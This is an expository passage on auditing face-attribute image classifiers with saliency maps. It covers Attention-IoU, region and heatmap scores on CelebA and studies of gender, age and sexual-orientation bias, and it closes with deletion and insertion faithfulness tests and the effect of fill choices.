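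Averaging the map's values within each region lets a small region score as high as a large one, but it can hide where most of the map's total lies. Suppose the hair occupies 100 cells, of which ten have the value 1 and the rest 0, while the mouth occupies two cells with the value 0.5. The mouth ranks higher, with an average of 0.5 against 0.1 for the hair, although the hair's total is ten times as large. An auditor should look at both the average and the total, particularly for hair, where a classifier may need only the fringe or the ends.

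A region's average also depends on how spread out the map is. A map with the value 1 everywhere would give all 19 regions a perfect score. Dividing a region's average by the average of the whole map corrects for this and gives the lift.

### Attention-IoU

Serianni and colleagues wanted a score that could compare a map with a mask and also with another map. Ordinary IoU and the pointing game both need at least one input with a definite outline. Their score, Attention-IoU, first divides each input by its total, so that its values add up to 1. For two inputs P and Q that already add up to 1, the score is

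B(P, Q) = Σ P · Q / Σ ((P + Q) / 2)²

The sums run over the cells of the grid. Identical inputs score 1, and inputs that don't overlap score 0. Multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change the score.

In the four-cell example, P is (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and Q is (1, 0, 0, 0). Only the first cell contributes to the numerator, which is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The cell-by-cell averages of P and Q are (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05), and their squares add up to 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.655. The score is 0.6 / 0.655 ≈ 0.92.

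Serianni and colleagues use this formula in two ways. The mask score compares the map for an attribute with a region mask:

mask score(t, r) = average over photographs of B(map for t, mask of r)

Here t is the target attribute and r is the region. The heatmap score replaces the mask with a map for a protected attribute p, computed from the same photograph:

heatmap score(t, p) = average over photographs of B(map for t, map for p)

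The heatmap score needs no expected region, so it can compare attributes such as Attractive and Male. A high score means that the classifier finds evidence for both attributes in the same places, though the evidence itself may differ. Glasses and eyebrows, for instance, are in the same part of the face, and a map contains no information about colour, shape or texture to distinguish them. Serianni and colleagues suspected that this explained the high heatmap score they found for Eyeglasses and Male.

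### What an uninformative map scores

A mask score of 0.57 might look respectable, but a uniform map can reach it. Suppose the grid has N cells and the mask covers a share f of them. Each cell of the uniform map has the value 1/N, and each of the fN cells in the mask has the value 1/(fN). The top of the fraction is then

fN · (1/N) · (1/(fN)) = 1/N

and the bottom is

¼ · (1/N + 2/N + 1/(fN)) = (3 + 1/f) / (4N)

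The score is therefore 4 / (3 + 1/f). It is 0.57 for a mask that covers a quarter of the picture and 0.80 for one that covers half.

The opposite extreme is a map with all its weight in a single cell of the mask. If the mask has n cells, the same calculation gives a score of 4 / (n + 3). The table compares the two extremes on an 8×8 grid, which a ResNet-50 produces from a 256×256-pixel photograph.

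| Cells in the mask | Share of the picture | Uniform map | All weight in one cell of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 25% | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.11 |

For hair that fills a quarter of the picture, the uniform map has a mask score of 0.57, while a map that lies entirely within the hair has a score of 0.21. Lift ranks them more sensibly, giving the uniform map 1 and the hair map 4. Mask scores for different regions are not directly comparable, because a score of 0.4 would be far above the uniform map's 0.06 for a mouth of one cell but below its 0.57 for hair.

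Serianni and colleagues prove that Attention-IoU is size-invariant in the narrow sense that the score stays the same when both inputs grow or shrink together, with zeros filling the rest of the grid. The proof doesn't apply to a uniform map, which covers the whole picture whatever the size of the mask.

Each score needs a baseline. The uniform map is the easiest to calculate, but it is too easy to beat on portraits, because a blurred spot in the middle of the picture overlaps with the eyes, nose and mouth on almost every face. A stricter baseline compares the map from one photograph with the mask from another. If the score hardly falls, it mostly reflects where faces usually appear in the picture rather than the individual face. The heatmap score needs the same check, since the maps for any two attributes may overlap simply because both are bright near the centre.

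### Missing objects and faulty outlines

Most photographs contain no eyeglasses, so the eyeglasses mask is empty and the denominator of Attention-IoU is zero. If software sets the score to 0 in such cases, the average depends more on how common glasses are than on the classifier. If one photograph in twenty contained glasses and each of those scored 0.8, the average would be 0.04. Serianni and colleagues attribute their low eyeglasses mask scores to this. *FaceX* avoids the problem by averaging only over photographs that contain the region.

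That leaves the photographs without glasses unexamined, although the classifier has to recognise them too. For these, the auditor can define a second expected region where a frame would be, such as the bridge of the nose and the area around the eyes. These scores belong in a separate average, because maps for "no" and "yes" predictions show different evidence.

Sometimes the label is positive but the object is out of sight, so even a perfect classifier could not find it. Wu and colleagues judged 55.8% of a sample of positive Wearing_Necklace labels to be wrong for the cropped photographs. They suspect that the original labellers saw the full pictures, where more of the neck was visible.

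Masks contain errors and arbitrary choices. Lee and colleagues' masks include the hidden part of a partly covered feature but leave out features that are completely hidden, so a hand may count as mouth if it covers half the mouth but not if it covers all of it. *EasyPortrait* (2023), a dataset for video-conferencing software, describes CelebAMask-HQ as ignoring such obstructions and credits *FaceOcc* (2022), which relabels them, with solving the problem.

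*FaceOcc* counts make-up with a clear border against the skin as an obstruction and subtracts obstructions from the face. An auditor of Heavy_Makeup who used the corrected masks could therefore remove some of the evidence the classifier should be using.

For photographs without hand-drawn masks, Sarridis and colleagues use a segmentation model built on FaRL, a network trained on faces. An outline that is a few pixels off matters little when each cell of the map covers 32×32 pixels. Missing an object is worse, because the photograph then drops out of the average for that region. If the model misses thin glasses frames more often on some groups of people than on others, it will skew comparisons between the groups. The risk is probably greater on photographs unlike those in CelebAMask-HQ, which mostly show celebrities facing the camera with their heads centred. The auditor can check a sample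 of masks from each group by eye and repeat the scoring with corrected outlines.

### From "where" to "what"

A high score for the hair does not reveal whether the classifier responds to its colour, length or texture. Sarridis and colleagues address this with high-impact patches. They cut every test photograph into small squares and add up the map's values in the part of each square that lies within a given region:

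V = Σ G · M · P

P is 1 inside the square and 0 outside. For each region, they then display the squares from the whole test set with the highest totals, such as the top 20. If nearly all the top squares for hair show blond hair, hair colour becomes a plausible explanation.

It is still only a hypothesis, because a square of blond hair also contains a certain texture and brightness, and the classifier may be responding to those. The selection shows only the extremes, and because each map has its own scale from 0 to 1, a faint response can rank as high as a strong one. The auditor should at least compare the top squares with random squares from the same region, since twenty squares of blond hair are weak evidence if most people in the test set are blond.

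Someone also has to name what the squares have in common and decide whether it is acceptable evidence. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gave a similar task to 137 online workers. For each of 768 ImageNet classes, the workers judged whether the five internal features that contributed most to the classifier's output were part of the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 468 of the 3,840 features were not part of the main object, and the researchers labelled these spurious. Asking whether a feature is part of the main object would not work for lipstick, because eye make-up is as much a part of the face as the lips are.

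### When a region is legitimate evidence

If further tests confirm that a map is faithful and that a classifier for Smiling relies on the area around the eyes, whether this is a fault depends on whether smiling changes that area, which the map cannot show.

Scientists often train an accurate model, explain it and then treat the explanation as a discovery about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that accuracy and faithfulness are not enough to justify that last step. Accuracy means that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Even if both were perfect, the model could still reach its answers in a different way from nature. Showing that it works the same way requires outside knowledge, such as an established theory or an experiment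 on the phenomenon being studied.

They accept that accuracy can be enough to justify relying on a model's predictions. Their argument still applies to an audit, even though an audit doesn't aim to discover how smiles work either, because an auditor who accepts or rejects the eyes as evidence of a smile is assuming something about faces. The knowledge behind that assumption has to come from anatomy or from watching people smile. The map would look the same if the classifier were responding to mascara, because the people who smile in the training photographs also tend to wear it.

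Knowing what causes what does not always settle the question. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Both depend on the moon and neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the strict statistical sense. A model could still predict tides quite well from the brightness of the night. Lipstick and eye make-up are similarly related, because both often follow from a decision to wear make-up.

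Whether eye make-up is good evidence for Wearing_Lipstick depends on which of their four criteria is applied. It is not relevant if the task is to detect colour on the lips. It works well on celebrities at public events but may fail on people who wear only lipstick. A person would look at the mouth first, but might well use the rest of the face if the photograph is blurred. The risk of harm depends on the use. A photo library that returns a few wrong pictures is less likely to harm anyone than a system that infers gender from the result.

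## Comparing attributes and groups of faces

A single map may reflect a quirk of one photograph. Averaging maps over many faces shows where the evidence usually lies and lets an auditor compare attributes or groups of people. Averaging only works if each cell covers roughly the same part of the face in every photograph, as it does in centred portraits. Even then, the average may not match any individual face. If a classifier uses the mouth on half of the faces and the eyes on the other half, the average map shows both at medium strength, just as it would if the classifier used both on every face.

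Serianni and colleagues lessen this problem by scoring each photograph separately and averaging the scores. They use average maps mainly as illustrations.

### Forty attributes against Male

They trained a ResNet-50 on 70% of the 30,000 photographs in CelebAMask-HQ and kept 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They repeated the training 20 times, so each score below is an average over 20 networks.

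Their first comparison covers the 17 CelebA attributes that have a matching mask. They found no strong link between the mask score and worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the artificial bird dataset, both had fallen as the planted bias grew. When the share of birds on a matching background rose from 50% to 100%, the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21. They describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional, though accuracy fell by about three quarters and the mask score by about two fifths. They attribute the different result on CelebA to its labels, each of which is correlated with many others, whereas Waterbirds has a single planted bias.

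A link might also fail to show up for two more mundane reasons. Mask scores depend on the size of the mask, so scores for lips and hair are hard to compare even when the classifier treats both attributes properly. Serianni and colleagues also left out any group that made up less than 1% of the test photographs (about 45 faces), which excludes the very rare combinations where a shortcut often does the most damage.

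The second comparison used the heatmap score, which needs no masks. Attributes' scores with Male ranged from 0.63 for Black_Hair to 0.94 for Wearing_Lipstick. Two flat patches of equal size that share a fraction x of their cells would score 2x / (1 + x), so 0.63 corresponds to sharing 46% of the cells and 0.94 to sharing 89%.

Serianni and colleagues compare these scores with the correlation between the classifier's predictions for each attribute and its predictions for Male. The table gives the absolute value of this correlation for the five attributes they examined closely.

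| Attribute | Correlation with Male | Heatmap score with Male |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing_Lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Blond_Hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Wavy_Hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Across all 40 attributes, the heatmap score tended to rise with the correlation. Mustache and Eyeglasses scored higher than this trend predicts, and Wavy_Hair scored lower. The pattern held in a repeat of the experiment with ten networks of another design, EfficientNetV2-S, and the five attributes kept their relative positions. The trend is therefore not specific to ResNet-50, although both designs were trained on the same photographs and labels.

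No score was close to zero. Each network appears to predict all 40 attributes from shared features. If so, any two of its maps are sums of the same channels with different weights, and they will overlap somewhat whichever attributes are compared. The differences between attributes are more informative than the scores themselves.

Some later work uses the name Attention-IoU for a different calculation. *SegDebias* (2025), which tries to remove bias from an image-and-text model, keeps the smallest set of patches that holds half of the attention, then computes ordinary IoU between those patches and the mask, so its scores for CelebA hair are not comparable with those above.

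Lipstick is the clearest case. The map for Male is brightest around the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and somewhat weaker on the nose and hair. The map for Wearing_Lipstick has almost the same profile, with slightly more weight on the mouth. The classifier's predictions for the two attributes have a correlation of 0.88, compared with the 0.789 that Park and He found between the labels, which suggests that the network exaggerates the connection. The two figures come from different sets of CelebA photographs, so the comparison is rough.

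### Eyeglasses and features in the same place

The score of 0.86 for Eyeglasses is surprising because its predictions correlate only weakly with those for Male. The classifier might be using gender to predict glasses, or glasses to predict gender. Alternatively, the score might come from different features in the same part of the face.

Serianni and colleagues trained one set of networks to predict Male using only faces without glasses, and another using only faces with glasses. They reasoned that if Male and Eyeglasses relied on the same features, those features would still be useful on faces with glasses, so the map for Male would stay on the eyes. Instead, it moved mainly to the mouth. They concluded that glasses cover the features the network normally uses for Male, and that the high score comes from different features in the same place.

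The experiment shows that predicting Male normally depends on something around the eyes that glasses can hide. It is weaker evidence that the original network did not use the glasses themselves. When everyone in the training set wears glasses, a new network cannot learn to use their presence as a cue for gender. In the full CelebA training set, glasses are quite a good cue. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that 79% of the faces labelled Eyeglasses are also labelled Male, compared with 42% of all faces. A classifier for Male could therefore have used the frames as well as the eyes behind them.

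For an audit of Eyeglasses, the more important question is whether gender influences the prediction of glasses. Co-location is the more convincing explanation here, because glasses are easy to see, which leaves little need for a shortcut. Eyeglasses had the highest average precision of the 40 attributes, at 0.998 after adjusting for how common the attribute is. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks faces that have an attribute above those that don't.

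### Mustache and correlations that run one way

A mustache almost guarantees the label Male. *SwordBench* counts 6,642 training faces with a mustache, of which 99.96% are labelled male. Among faces without a mustache, roughly 39% are labelled male. An ordinary correlation coefficient understates this kind of relationship, because knowing that someone is male does little to predict whether he has a mustache.

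Serianni and colleagues split the heatmap score by group to see how the classifier handled it.

| Faces | Heatmap score of Mustache with Male |
|---|---|
| Labelled not male | 0.94 |
| Labelled male, no mustache | 0.82 |
| Labelled male, with mustache | 0.84 |

They infer that the classifier relies heavily on gender to rule out a mustache on faces labelled not male, but less so for men, because some men have mustaches and others don't. This is a sensible strategy for the training data. It would fail on a woman with a mustache, but CelebA contains so few such women that the errors would barely affect ordinary accuracy.

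The middle row complicates this reading. On a clean-shaven man, the correct answers are "yes" for Male and "no" for Mustache. Because these maps start from the absolute value of the logit, the first shows evidence for "male" and the second shows evidence against a mustache. A masculine feature that the classifier associates with mustaches would appear only in the first map, so a shared reliance on gender cannot explain the overlap score of 0.82. Much of that score must come from different features in the same places, and a bare upper lip could be the right evidence for "no mustache". The rise to 0.94 on faces labelled not male is a better sign of reliance on gender than the overall score of 0.90. By the same reasoning, the 0.86 for Eyeglasses looks less remarkable.

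*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports a similar split for a bias that the researchers planted. They trained a smile classifier on a selection of CelebA faces in which smiling was more strongly associated with women, and compared maps for a concept with maps for the classifier's decision. The average score was highest for smiling women and lowest for smiling men, the group that runs counter to the planted association. An average over all the test faces would have hidden this difference.

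### Blond and wavy hair

Blond_Hair and Wavy_Hair seem to require the same region, and their predictions are about equally correlated with those for Male, but their heatmap scores were 0.72 and 0.65. For the flat patches, these scores correspond to sharing 56% and 48% of the cells. The scores varied by only 0.02 to 0.03 between networks, so the gap is unlikely to come from chance differences in training.

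The region scores show where the gap comes from. Both hair maps have more weight on the hair and less on the eyes than the map for Male. The increase on the hair is larger for Blond_Hair than for Wavy_Hair, so the Blond_Hair map matches its expected region better. Its decrease around the eyes is smaller, so it also overlaps more with Male. An auditor who used only one of the two scores could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which attribute is more biased, depending on the score chosen.

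Serianni and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that the labels for wavy hair are inconsistent, which could make its maps less reliable. The classifier did perform worse on wavy hair, with an adjusted average precision of 0.80 compared with 0.96 for blond hair. The second is a confounder, an unlabeled property correlated with both blond hair and Male.

They tested the second explanation by changing the training data. For each hair attribute, they selected equal-sized subsets of the training photographs in which the correlation between the labels for the attribute and Male ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. They trained networks on each subset and used Kendall's τ to measure whether the heatmap score rose and fell with the strength of the correlation. For Wavy_Hair, τ was 0.785, so the overlap with Male generally shrank as the correlation weakened. For Blond_Hair, τ was 0.007, so there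 was no consistent trend.

Serianni and colleagues say in their conference slides that the flat result for Blond_Hair suggests an "unlabeled confounder distinct from Male". They add in the paper that methods that rebalance the training data might struggle with this attribute, because label proportions would not be the source of the bias.

Blond hair might correlate with a confounder, such as a hairstyle or a kind of make-up that also helps to predict Male, and changing the number of blond men in the training set would not necessarily remove that correlation. But the experiment does not identify such a property, and a flat trend has at least two other explanations.

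The simplest explanation for overlap between the maps is co-location, where both attributes depend on the same part of the face. A classifier for blond hair could reasonably use the colour of the eyebrows or the skin next to them. The Male attribute also depends on the area around the eyes, so the maps would overlap there even if the hair classifier made no use of gender. Changing the proportion of blond men would not change that overlap, which would suggest that this part of the score is unrelated to gender bias.

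The heatmap score might also be too coarse to detect a change in the features the classifier uses. Conventionally trained networks do badly on blond men, so gender affects their predictions. If a more balanced training set improved accuracy on blond men while the maps stayed the same, the network would have started using different features in the same regions. Reporting the accuracy on blond men for each training subset would help distinguish such a change from a confounder that survives rebalancing.

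The result for wavy hair is easier to interpret because the heatmap score changed when the researchers changed the suspected cause. It may also be related to the poor labels. If a network can't learn a clear rule for waviness, relying on gender improves its predictions more than it would for blond hair, which the network can recognize directly. That advantage disappears as the correlation with gender weakens.

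### Attractiveness in four groups

The Attractive attribute has no expected region, but comparing groups may still show that a classifier applies different standards to them. Park and He examined this in CelebA, treating the label as a record of the labellers' judgements rather than assuming it measures attractiveness.

Park and He's strongest evidence comes from the labels. They sorted the 39 attributes other than Attractive into seven bundles that tend to occur together and assigned each photograph to the bundle it fitted best. In the bundle of youth, make-up and smiling, an estimated 75% of women and 28% of men had the label Attractive. In the bundle of ageing, facial hair and neckties, the figures were 6% and 10%. Women were more likely to have the label overall, but the drop from the youthful, feminine bundle to the other was much larger for them. The size of this difference is uncertain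 because the second bundle contains few women. When Park and He rebuilt the bundles without using the Male label, only 255 of the 21,030 photographs in the corresponding bundle showed women.

They then trained an image classifier for Attractive and divided the faces into four groups using the labels Young and Male. For each group, they took the 64 faces with the highest predicted probability of being attractive and averaged their Grad-CAM maps.

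| Group | Brightest part of the average map | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | Centre of the face, especially nose and mouth | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Older women | Along the nose towards the mouth | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Young men | Forehead and mouth | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Older men | Upper forehead | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The last row can show both high accuracy and low average precision because, if few older men have the label, a classifier can be right most of the time by answering "no". Average precision is also lower when positive labels are rare, and Park and He did not adjust for that here, so the low figure does not prove that the classifier ranks older men badly.

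The maps have more serious limits. The classifier is a ResNet-18 pretrained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet. Park and He froze all its layers except the last, so further training could change only how much each existing feature map counted towards Attractive. The network could not develop a new detector for wrinkles or lipstick. Its maps show where features learned for objects are useful for this label, and a network trained fully on faces might use other regions. An advantage of using a standard ResNet-18 is that Grad-CAM is exact for it, apart from the negative values it deletes.

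Choosing the 64 highest-scoring faces from each group narrows the results further. They show what the classifier responds to in those faces, but not why it rejects a typical older woman, which is where a double standard would do harm. Sixty-four faces are also a smaller share of a large group than of a small one, so the selection is stricter for larger groups. A pose or hairstyle shared among the 64 could also shift the average map. Auditors could check this by drawing several random samples from each group, including faces the classifier rejects, and measuring how much the average map varies.

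Park and He call the map analysis exploratory and say that it does not identify which properties the classifier uses. They also trained separate models for women and men on only the other attribute labels, without the photographs. In these models, a receding hairline tended to lower the prediction for women and raise it for men. The hairline is at the upper forehead, where the map for older men was brightest. Both results are consistent with the classifier using the hairline, but grey hair or the lighting on a bare forehead could produce the same map.

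### Facial expression and age

A classifier can treat two groups very differently while its maps look almost the same. In *Bridging the gap in FER*, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of network to recognise seven facial expressions, using about 257,000 photographs from the AffectNet dataset. They tested the networks on posed portraits of children, adults under 60 and people aged 60 or over. They computed each map from the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, fitted it to a standard face shape and averaged the maps for each expression and age group. Fitting the maps this way gives more precise averages than only roughly centring the portraits.

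The maps varied considerably between expressions. In ConvNeXt, the most accurate of the three networks, predictions of happiness depended on the forehead and the corners of the mouth, and predictions of disgust on the nose and the whole mouth. Predictions of sadness, anger and the neutral expression all depended on the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the lips.

The maps varied little between age groups. The nose mattered less for disgust in older people, and the forehead mattered less for sad and neutral faces as age increased. Accuracy differed much more, with ConvNeXt's average F1 score at 0.84 for adults under 60 and 0.75 for older people. The largest drop was for neutral faces. All three networks often mistook older people's neutral faces for sad or angry ones, and they also confused sadness with disgust in older faces.

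Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and folds cause the extra mistakes on older faces. A crease beside the nose or mouth may be a sign of disgust in a young face and a permanent feature of an older one. A network that relies on that area would have similar maps for both groups but make more mistakes on older faces, so similar maps are poor evidence of equal treatment. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by adding or removing wrinkles.

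The small differences between age groups should also be treated with caution, because the networks disagreed about some of them. For happiness, MobileNetV3 gave more importance to the nose in older people, but the other two networks did not. For fear, ConvNeXt's map was bright on the forehead and chin, while MobileNetV3 spread its weight more evenly over the eyes, forehead and mouth. A finding from one network may therefore reflect that network's design more than ageing.

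Age was also confounded with the source of the photographs. All the older faces came from one collection, FACES, with 114 pictures for each expression except surprise, which had none. The younger adults came from five collections. Differences in lighting, cameras or instructions to the people posing could have affected both the maps and the errors. FACES also includes younger adults, so comparing age groups within that collection would remove much of the problem.

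### Sexual orientation and what a region can mean

An older dispute shows how much can depend on the interpretation of a region. In 2017 Wang and Kosinski announced a classifier trained on 35,326 photographs from a US dating website. Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person of the same sex, it picked out the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. They attributed part of this accuracy to differences in facial structure, which they linked to hormones before birth. In support, they reported that the classifier did better than chance using only the outline of the face, and argued that people can't easily change that outline.

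Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, proposed more ordinary explanations. Wang and Kosinski's average faces differed visibly in make-up, glasses and facial hair, and these habits also differed between the groups in a survey of 8,000 Americans. Among women, a simple model using seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether they wore eyeshadow or had long hair, reached 70% accuracy, almost the same as the classifier, and the eyeshadow question alone gave 63%.

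They also answered the argument about the outline of the face. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, so a difference in how people hold the camera could look like a difference in bone structure. Because both explanations involve the same region, even a perfectly faithful map that highlighted the jaw could not have settled the dispute.

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating websites. A neural network reached 68% for men and 77% for women. Another model, trained on faces so blurred that little more than the main colours remained, still reached 63% and 72%. Much of the signal in these photographs therefore doesn't require a detailed view of the face, and some of it may come from the background.

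Other results from the same study counted against parts of the critics' account. Leuner found no correlation between head angle and sexual orientation, and the models still did better than chance after he controlled for glasses and facial hair. The predictions also stayed the same for portraits in which the critics had deliberately changed their appearance, though those portraits show very few people. Leuner left open how much of the signal comes from facial structure and how much from grooming and lifestyle. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, objected more broadly that such studies strip away the social context that gives these cues their meaning.

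Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh studied the stereotypes directly in *Physiognomy Revisited* (October 2026). They started from 1,002 computer-generated faces and asked image models from Google and OpenAI to make each person "look" gay or straight, in combination with four racial or ethnic labels. Classifiers identified the word in the prompt 83% to 88% of the time, compared with about 50% when both sets of pictures came from the same prompt. These results describe how the models draw people in response to the words, not what gay or straight people look like.

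To find out which parts of the face differed, Datta and colleagues trained another classifier on top of a frozen image-and-text model. They computed maps with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the picture changes in steps from a blank image to the real one. The table shows the share of the map in four of the eight regions they measured.

| Faces | Skin | Hair | Neck | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
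| Female-presenting, "gay" | 35.4% | 48.7% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| Female-presenting, "straight" | 36.7% | 48.5% | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| Male-presenting, "gay" | 52.1% | 27.2% | 13.4% | 0.5% |
| Male-presenting, "straight" | 58.4% | 22.0% | 11.3% | 0.5% |

Datta and colleagues stress that hair matters much more in female-presenting faces, and connect this with the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. But hair's share is almost identical for the two prompts, so the main contrast is between female- and male-presenting faces. Long hair fills more of a picture, and these shares are not adjusted for area. Dividing each share by the area of its region, a measure called lift, would show how much of the contrast remains.

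The tiny share for the mouth is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. In a sample of the OpenAI images, the width and openness of the mouth differed measurably between the two prompts. When Datta and colleagues kept only faces with similarly open mouths, accuracy fell to 72%, which suggests that expression had helped the classifier. The smaller sample may account for some of the drop. A smile also changes the cheeks, which belong to the skin region in these masks, so the map may have attributed the mouth's effect to the skin.

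## Checking a map by changing the image

Region scores and group averages assume that the map correctly shows which regions the classifier uses. An auditor can test this by changing the part of the photograph that the map highlights and measuring how much the logit changes. If the map for Smiling is brightest at the mouth, hiding the mouth should lower the logit more than hiding an equally large piece of cheek. The test needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works for any network and any kind of map. However, it is hard to remove something from a photograph without adding something else that the classifier reacts to.

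### Occlusion and RISE

The oldest version, occlusion, slides a plain patch over the photograph and maps how much the score falls at each position. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, moved a 64×64-pixel square eight pixels at a time across a 224×224-pixel picture.

Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If one lens is enough for a classifier to predict Eyeglasses, covering either lens alone doesn't change the prediction, and the map shows no importance at either eye.

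Petsiuk and colleagues designed RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) to hide many places at once. It draws a random 7×7 grid in which each cell is kept or hidden with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a random distance. Multiplying the photograph by this mask dims the hidden parts to black. After thousands of masks (8,000 for a ResNet-50), the importance of a pixel is

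S(pixel) = average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible

Suppose a smile classifier gives a score of 0.9 when the mouth and eyes are both visible, 0.8 for the mouth alone, 0.2 for the eyes alone and 0.1 for neither. RISE averages the scores from the masks that show each region, so the mouth gets (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 and the eyes get (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55. A region with no influence would get 0.5, the average over all four masks. Values in a RISE map are meaningful only relative to that average, so the eyes' 0.55 indicates a small influence.

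### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised, checks a map from any source, including occlusion and RISE. It removes pixels from most to least important according to the map and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly.

| Share of pixels removed | None | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
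| Confidence, removing in the map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Confidence, removing in random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The score is the area under the curve. Each quarter step contributes its width times the average of the confidences at its two ends:

map: ¼ × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30
random: ¼ × (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.20) = 0.55

A smaller area is better, so this map's 0.30 clearly beats random order's 0.55. The 0.30 would mean little on its own, because a prediction that starts at a confidence of 0.5 gets a small area in any order.

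The insertion test works in reverse, starting from a heavily blurred copy and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues measured deletion areas of 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and insertion areas of 0.727 for RISE and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It recommends deletion because the image stays close to the real photograph in the early steps. In *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), Kurek, Trejter and colleagues pair deletion with a check that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. If the map is right, accuracy should then stay high for many steps.

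For yes-or-no attributes, deletion can be uninformative on faces without the attribute. A blank picture contains no eyeglasses, so a classifier may predict "no" just as confidently after the test has removed the whole face. For faces with the attribute, it is better to plot the logit than the probability, which barely changes while the classifier is very confident.

### What to put in place of the missing pixels

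The classifier's training data contained no faces with a black rectangle over the mouth. The smile logit for such an image may fall because the lips are hidden, because the dark shape resembles a beard, or because the network behaves erratically on unfamiliar images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this problem can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the original drop came mainly from the unfamiliar look of the altered photographs.

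Every fill has this problem to some degree. Petsiuk and colleagues begin insertion from a blurred picture because an oval region on a plain canvas may look like a balloon. For deletion they chose a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. On a face, blurring the mouth hides the curve of a smile but leaves a reddish smudge, so it would test Smiling much better than Wearing_Lipstick. Filling the mouth with skin colour removes both the curve and the colour but leaves a face without a mouth.

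### Breast scans and silicon wafers

Two studies from 2026 show how much the fill can affect evaluations of attention maps. In September, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared maps for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. It removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged and blocked the patch in the attention computation, so that no other token could use it. The table gives deletion areas.

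| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, Grad-CAM barely beats random order and HiResCAM does slightly worse, but with attention masking Grad-CAM is far ahead. Grad-CAM's score hardly changes between the two columns, while the random score rises from 0.355 to 0.512. The black value was darker than anything in the real scans, so a few black patches anywhere were probably enough to ruin the prediction. The random score of 0.355 is close to the one third expected from guessing among three classes, which leaves little room for a good map to score lower.

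Attention maps also beat random order under attention masking. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and rollout 0.413, so both contain some information about what the model uses. Grad-CAM's lead over them seems to come largely from being class-specific. Averaging its maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, worsened its score to 0.475, behind both attention maps. These results come from one model that classified only 57% of its 116 test scans correctly, and the ranking may differ for a more accurate model.

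In May, Jia and colleagues had reported a result more favourable to attention. Their classifiers identify defect patterns on silicon wafers from small grids that record which chips work. Rollout on a small vision transformer had a deletion area of 0.211, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM on three other networks. These figures are averages over three training runs, with deleted regions filled with zeros. The next table uses one run per network, so its numbers differ slightly.

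| Network and map | Zero fill | Blur fill | RISE map, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

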